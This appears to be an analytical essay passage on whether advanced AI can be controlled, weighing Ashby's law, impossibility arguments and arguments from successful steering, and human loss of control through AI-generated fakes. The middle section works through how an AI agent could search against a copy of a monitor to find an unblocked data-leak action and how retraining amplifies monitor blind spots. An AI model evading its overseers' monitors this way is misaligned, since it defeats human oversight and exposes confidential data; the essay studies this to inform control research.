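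Yampolskiy sets the standard so high because, he says, partial safety doesn't exist when a failure could end humanity. This is a good argument for demanding far more than success in 95 weeks out of 100. But a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster fails his test, and so does one with a 50% chance, so we learn very little from a failure about how dangerous a system is.

### Control needed and control available

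*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out Landry's argument in nine steps. The fifth is that an AI would need more control to protect its goals against evolution than is available "to any system of any type". Ellen agrees that this is the main point in dispute. The post does not give the proof of this step and argues only that the argument as a whole is plausible.

It supports the fifth step with an analogy. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas because the movements of its molecules average out, but they can predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only for a limited time, because small errors grow. If the world resembles the three bodies, even a superintelligence could not foresee the effects of its actions.

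However, an operator can control a system without forecasting it far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path under the pull of the Sun and the Earth, and its operators keep it there with small thruster burns every few weeks. When errors grow, operators must keep correcting them quickly enough, but failure isn't certain. Landry's case is harder because nobody has equations that describe the system, and the parts that escape correction multiply.

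Commenters objected that people run many systems with very low failure rates and that small errors don't necessarily build up. *Lenses of Control*, a sequel, replies that engineers succeed at narrow, well-defined tasks, whereas a general AI would have to suppress harmful variants everywhere and without fail. Neither side has measured anything, and the fifth step remains a hypothesis until someone shows that the control needed is above some level and the control available is below it.

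A critic in the discussion of *The Control Problem* thought the arguments showed at most a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. To show that a more intelligent species can restrain itself over the long term, the critic cited India, where most Hindus have never accepted eating cattle. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be right, but showing that control is practically impossible would take evidence about how hard it is in practice, and Ashby's law does not provide that evidence.

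### What survives of the argument

To count the responses an operator needs, an assessor has to list the disturbances, but a system that searches for new actions can find disturbances missing from any list. Suppose a monitor blocks 50 known ways of leaking data, and one in a million of an AI agent's other possible actions would also cause a leak. An agent that picks 1,000 of those other actions a day at random would leak data about once in 1,000 days. An agent that searches for an unblocked leak, and can test 100,000 actions a day on a copy of the monitor, would find one in about ten days and could then use it every day.

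The operator might have found in testing that 999,999 actions in a million were harmless, and concluded that the system had plenty of buffering. That figure was correct for actions picked at random, but the buffering doesn't protect against an agent that repeats the one harmful action. The operator therefore can't assume that buffering measured on ordinary disturbances will work against a system that chooses its actions by search.

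Selection can produce the same result even if nothing in the system is trying to escape. Ellen points out that error correction removes the harmful variants it detects and leaves the undetected ones to spread. The more often an operator retrains a system to remove what a monitor flags, the more the monitor's blind spots matter.

An operator can improve on a fixed list of forbidden actions by listing permitted actions instead, which also blocks new methods that nobody has thought of. But this blocks useful new actions too, and an agent may still combine permitted actions harmfully, for example by reading a confidential file and then sending an ordinary email. Once staff notice a leak, they may be able to close the gap with a single new response. Success then depends on whether the operator finds gaps faster than the system does, and a far more capable system would have a large advantage.

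So Ashby's law helps to explain one way a capable AI could defeat its overseers. But the danger comes from goals or selection pressures that favour getting round them, and the number of things a system can do is not evidence that such goals or pressures exist.

### The argument from successful steering

The opposite argument starts from what operators can visibly do:

1. One lever can control many quantities.
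2. Operators need to control only the outcomes they care about.
3. Companies plainly steer their systems. If they change a chatbot's instructions, its tone changes, and if they change a ranking weight, the feed changes.
4. So they are in control.

*What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (Ellen, writing as Remmelt, 2025) lists several versions of this reasoning. One is that language models already do much of what people want, so more advanced AI could too. Another is that engineers have solved other problems that seemed impossible.

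If a company repeatedly predicts correctly what a new setting will do, that is better evidence that it controls the system than a count of possible behaviours is that it doesn't. But the evidence covers only the outcomes the company predicted, under the conditions in which it tried the settings.

An operator who controls one outcome may not control another, and one reason is that the two may be weakly coupled. If exposure barely affects the supply of creators, the ranking operator can change exposure at will for years and still have no useful influence over supply.

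Operators may also control something other than what matters. *Lenses of Control* gives the example of jet aircraft, whose engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes but have put much less effort into limiting the harm flying does to society. Similarly, a chatbot company could control its bot's tone very well without knowing whether lonely users now see less of their friends. The post uses the jets to suggest that such wider effects are very hard to control, but it also says that people have made little effort to control them, so the example is better evidence of neglect than of difficulty.

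An operator can also run out of levers. This happened to the ranking operator in week 25, and until then the dashboard had shown perfect control. A company that adds a line to its chatbot's instructions after every mistake may be in a similar position, getting good results until the instructions become too long for the model to follow reliably.

Success with today's systems is even weaker evidence about much more capable ones. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that evidence from systems less capable than people doesn't readily transfer to superhuman ones. A restriction may work now only because the system can't find a way around it. The operator would have to retest the restriction on each more capable model, with someone trying to defeat it.

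### The dictator's one man-power

Both arguments should also apply to ordinary organisations, and Ashby's remark that Hitler regulated Germany with only one man-power provides a test. A dictator of 80 million people who issued 360,000 bits a day, the amount Ashby's general could dictate, could make one yes-or-no decision about each person roughly every seven months.

Germany rearmed and went to war on Hitler's orders, although the population could do vastly more than he could respond to. Ministries, the army and the police made most of the detailed decisions, fear prevented many acts of resistance, and much of what people did each day made no difference to rearmament or the war. If the impossibility argument were valid, Hitler could have controlled nothing, and no prime minister, company director or head teacher could ever have controlled anything either.

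Rearmament shows that he could bring about some large outcomes through people who carried out his orders. The argument from successful steering would wrongly treat this as proof of total control. Officials who hid bad news or pursued their own plans could still decide many other outcomes, and he might never find out.

Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who reject the idea of controlling a society. Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and they recommend adapting to how it works. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions is close to what they mean by control. They add that without the word "control", it would be hard to distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who cannot.

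However, organisations are an imperfect guide to advanced AI. A director's employees have roughly the same abilities as the director, need their wages, and work beside colleagues who can notice what they do. Ellen makes the related point that children depend on the adults who instruct them, whereas self-sufficient machinery would not depend on people. Delegation to a much more capable AI could therefore fail in ways that delegation to a ministry does not.

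### Losing control without AI gaining it

Both arguments are about whether people control the AI. Chin and colleagues think this leaves out another danger. They define control as setting and reaching goals, so people can lose control of something they value even if no AI gains control of it. AI far below superintelligence can cause this loss.

Part of their explanation uses requisite variety. AI can add to the disturbances people face, for example when courts receive large amounts of fabricated evidence, academic journals receive fake papers, or people see more online content than they can take in. It can also reduce the range of responses available to them. Skills fade when people rely on AI for a long time, and organisations may dismiss staff because they wrongly believe AI can replace them.

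Suppose a journal's editors can assess 1,000 papers a month and receive 900. Then 4,000 AI-written fakes start arriving each month, and the editors can't recognise a fake without assessing it. If they choose papers at random, they now assess only about 20% of the genuine ones. If the publisher has also dismissed 30% of the editors, the figure falls to about 14%. The editors still decide whether to publish each paper they read, but they can no longer reach their goal of publishing the best work they receive.

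How much this matters depends on the level considered. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. If one journal is overwhelmed, scientists can publish elsewhere and research as a whole may hardly suffer, but they lose that option if every journal is overwhelmed at once.

These examples show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't show whether humanity is losing control overall, because AI can also give people more ways to respond. The journal could use software to screen submissions, or charge a fee that makes mass fakery expensive, although a fee would also exclude some honest authors. Tracking the trend would require measuring the same outcome over several years, such as the share of genuine papers that get a proper review.

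The distinction also limits what a proof about controlling AI could show. Even if nobody could control a particular AI system, people would still control their food supply as long as farms and shops could withstand whatever that system did. And the journal's editors can lose control even if every fake paper comes from a chatbot that did exactly what its user asked.
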